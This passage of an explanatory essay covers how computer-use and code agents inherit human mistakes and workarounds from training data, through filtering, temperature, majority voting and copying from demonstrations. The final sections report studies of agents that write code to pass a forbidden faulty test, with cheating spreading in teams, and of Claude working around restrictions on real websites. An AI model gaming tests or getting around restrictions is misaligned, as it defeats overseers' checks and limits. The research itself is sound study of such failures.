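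The gain from filtering probably depends on how flawed the original recordings were. In *WebSTAR*, more than half of the steps failed, whereas a careful person might get only a few steps in 100 wrong. In *ANCHOR*, where annotators had checked the original runs, a similar filter added only one to three completed tasks out of 214. Filtering slips from human recordings could easily have an effect closer to the one in *ANCHOR*.

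The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents learn to repeat actions from flawed training runs. An existing phone agent generated the runs, and it sometimes repeated an action because it was stuck or tapped again because a page was slow to load. According to the report, training on these repeated taps teaches a new agent to keep repeating itself when it is stuck, which causes loops in actual use.

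To address this, the developers filter individual steps, dropping the repeated taps from the training targets but keeping the action that gets the agent out of the loop, such as pressing Back. The report doesn't compare this agent with one trained on the repeats, so the explanation rests on the developers' own diagnosis. A person could produce the same pattern. If the expenses system is slow and the clerk clicks "Submit" three times, her recording contains two clicks that an agent shouldn't learn.

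### Adding other actions to human recordings

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) added new actions to recordings instead of removing them. Two people recorded 312 tasks on Windows in a single day. They could discard a recording they were unhappy with or rewrite the task to match what they had done, and automatic rules removed faulty steps. For each recorded screen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet then proposed nine other actions and gave its reasoning for each, but none of these actions were carried out.

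The researchers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on different versions of the data and tested it on 141 Windows tasks.

| Training data | Who chose the actions | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| None | – | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings | People | 17.2% |
| 3,120 runs by Claude | Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human recordings and 2,808 runs by Claude | Both | 26.9% |
| 312 human recordings with nine alternatives per step | People for one action in ten, Claude for the rest | 36.0% |

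The human recordings alone helped a little, in contrast to AgentNet's effect on UI-TARS. This model was much larger, and the recordings were already fairly clean. With the alternatives added, the trained model did better than Claude, which completed 32.6% of the tasks. He, Jin and Liu suggest that the human recordings kept the work on a reliable path, while Claude's errors could build up when it did a whole task alone.

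The gain doesn't seem to come mainly from cancelling out people's misclicks. In 50 tasks that only the trained model completed, the researchers found better planning, with more checking and self-correction, but no significant improvement in clicking accuracy. The alternatives also made the training set ten times larger. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data improved only from 5.0% to 6.4%.

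The recordings also left a gap in what the agent learned, so it could make mistakes even if no annotator had made them. More than 90% of the recordings had 15 steps or fewer. Raising the limit on the agent's own runs from 30 steps to 50 lowered its success rate from 36.0% to 31.4%, mainly because the agent didn't recognise that it had finished and went on to spoil correct results.

Still, this method should weaken the influence of a slip. If the clerk clicks "Delete claim" by mistake and all nine of Claude's alternatives click "Attach receipt", the slip is only one of ten training targets for that screen. Her workaround of splitting a 700-euro claim is harder to counteract, because once the history shows that she filed one half, Claude may also propose filing the other.

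### How imitation can remove mistakes

An agent that has learned to click "Delete claim" one time in ten doesn't have to do so one time in ten. Language models have a setting called temperature, written τ, that controls how often they choose less likely actions. In its usual form, it changes the learned probabilities P like this:

P_τ(a) = P(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b P(b)^(1/τ)

At τ = 1, the agent chooses actions with the learned probabilities. As τ approaches 0, it always takes the most likely action. Suppose the clerk accidentally deletes something in three of 100 attempts to attach a receipt and splits 95 of 100 large claims, and an agent has learned these habits exactly.

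| Temperature | Clicks "Delete claim" by mistake | Splits a large claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% |

The same setting that removes her slips makes her workaround universal.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can use this effect to outperform the people it learned from. They assume that every person is equally likely to have supplied each example. A perfect imitator at τ = 1 then behaves like an average of its demonstrators, so it can't outperform the best of them. At a low temperature, it follows the majority vote of its demonstrators.

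A vote can help even with one demonstrator. If a person usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random, the best action is still the most common one in the recordings. An imitator that always takes it will do better than the person did.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They had about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included the moves and result of each game but not the ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. They didn't surpass the players in their training data at high temperatures.

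Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

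The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500 and 2000 players. Players near 1500 may all lack the same knowledge. In positions common enough to compare, the moves in this dataset also varied less than in the other two.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the vote on invented facts, to control exactly which ones each simulated expert got wrong. Each of the 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A small language model trained on text by all of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. About 20 experts agreed on each correct answer, while the other 80 split their votes among many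 wrong ones. If 30 of those 80 had shared the same false belief, it would have outvoted the correct answer.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often do share their misconceptions. A model can then still outperform its demonstrators if the people who know a subject produce more of the examples about it. For two demonstrators, a and b, this requires

E[(r_a − r_b) · (g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well each person handles a given case, g is the probability that an example of that case comes from that person, and E is the average over cases. In an office, the condition would hold if the accountants who know which projects have closed also recorded most of the claims for recently closed projects. It could easily fail for large claims if the clerks who travel most file most of them and are also the ones who have learned to split claims, because the recordings would then overrepresent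 that workaround.

Combining recordings from several clerks should remove some of the clerk's errors but not others. Other clerks won't usually confuse the same two buttons on the same screen, so taking the most common action should remove that mistake. But if nobody in the department heard that project 417 had closed, everyone will charge trips to it. And if four clerks out of five split 95% of their large claims and the fifth splits 5%, 77% of the large claims in their combined recordings will be split. At a temperature close to 0, an agent trained on those recordings would split every large claim.

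### Common bugs in code

Code models learn from public code, which contains bugs, and they can copy those bugs. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) examined bugs confined to a single statement. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, reproduced known bugs word for word up to twice as often as it produced the known correct versions. It also helped avoid some other single-statement bugs.

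After programmers fix a bug, the faulty version usually remains in the project's history beside the correction. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example of GPT-3.5 completing code with the original bug. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the example shows that having the correct version somewhere in the training data isn't enough to stop a model from reproducing the bug.

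One reason may be that mistakes average out only when many people have faced the same situation. A line in a program may have only one author, so a model that has memorised it has no other versions to average. Chess has a milder form of this problem, because most positions after about the fifteenth move are unique and the model has to treat similar positions alike. Recordings of work in a company's internal software could be closer to the code example. If only one clerk has filed a claim for a cancelled conference, an agent may copy what she did, including any mistakes.

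A mistake can also influence a model without being a training target. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested code models on completing partial programs. A single potential bug in the code provided cut one model's test pass rate by more than half. Step-level filtering deliberately leaves mistakes in the history, so it matters that the history also contains their corrections.

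### Copying a workaround without training

An agent can also copy a demonstration it reads while working. *UI-Mate* gave its agent demonstrations for 30 OSWorld tasks, chosen because the agent had failed them without help but a stronger agent could solve them. The demonstrations raised the average score from 40.3% to 65.8% but lowered the score on four tasks, even though annotators had removed redundant steps and error-recovery loops. *UI-Mate* suggests that the agent may have misapplied the demonstrated procedure or followed it when a different action was needed.

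To discourage rigid copying, the team trained the agent with only the key actions from each part of a demonstration, so it had to work out the missing steps from the screen. Some training examples also included demonstrations that didn't fit the current screen. This should help when a button has moved. It protects less against the clerk's workaround, because nothing on the screen conflicts with filing two smaller claims.

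In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid studied forbidden shortcuts by giving AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone cheated this way.

Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16. Each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round the file was empty, yet 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

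These first cheats can't have been copied from teammates, because there were no earlier cheats to copy. A description of what would count as success was enough to produce them. An agent in the expenses system might likewise discover claim-splitting if it were told in its instructions that any claim below 500 euros is approved without review.

Vaid also found that agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. These agents copied from a file, not from training data, so the result doesn't predict what training on workarounds would do. The nearest equivalent for the clerk would be an agent that looks through her old claims before filing a new one and finds many pairs of claims just under 500 euros, all paid. Unlike Vaid's agents, which had read the rule they were breaking, the expenses agent might never have seen the approval policy.

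In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The clerk does something similar, but that doesn't establish that Claude learned the behaviour from recordings of people. Training that rewards finished tasks could also produce it, and a third of Vaid's team agents broke a rule before they had seen anyone else do it.
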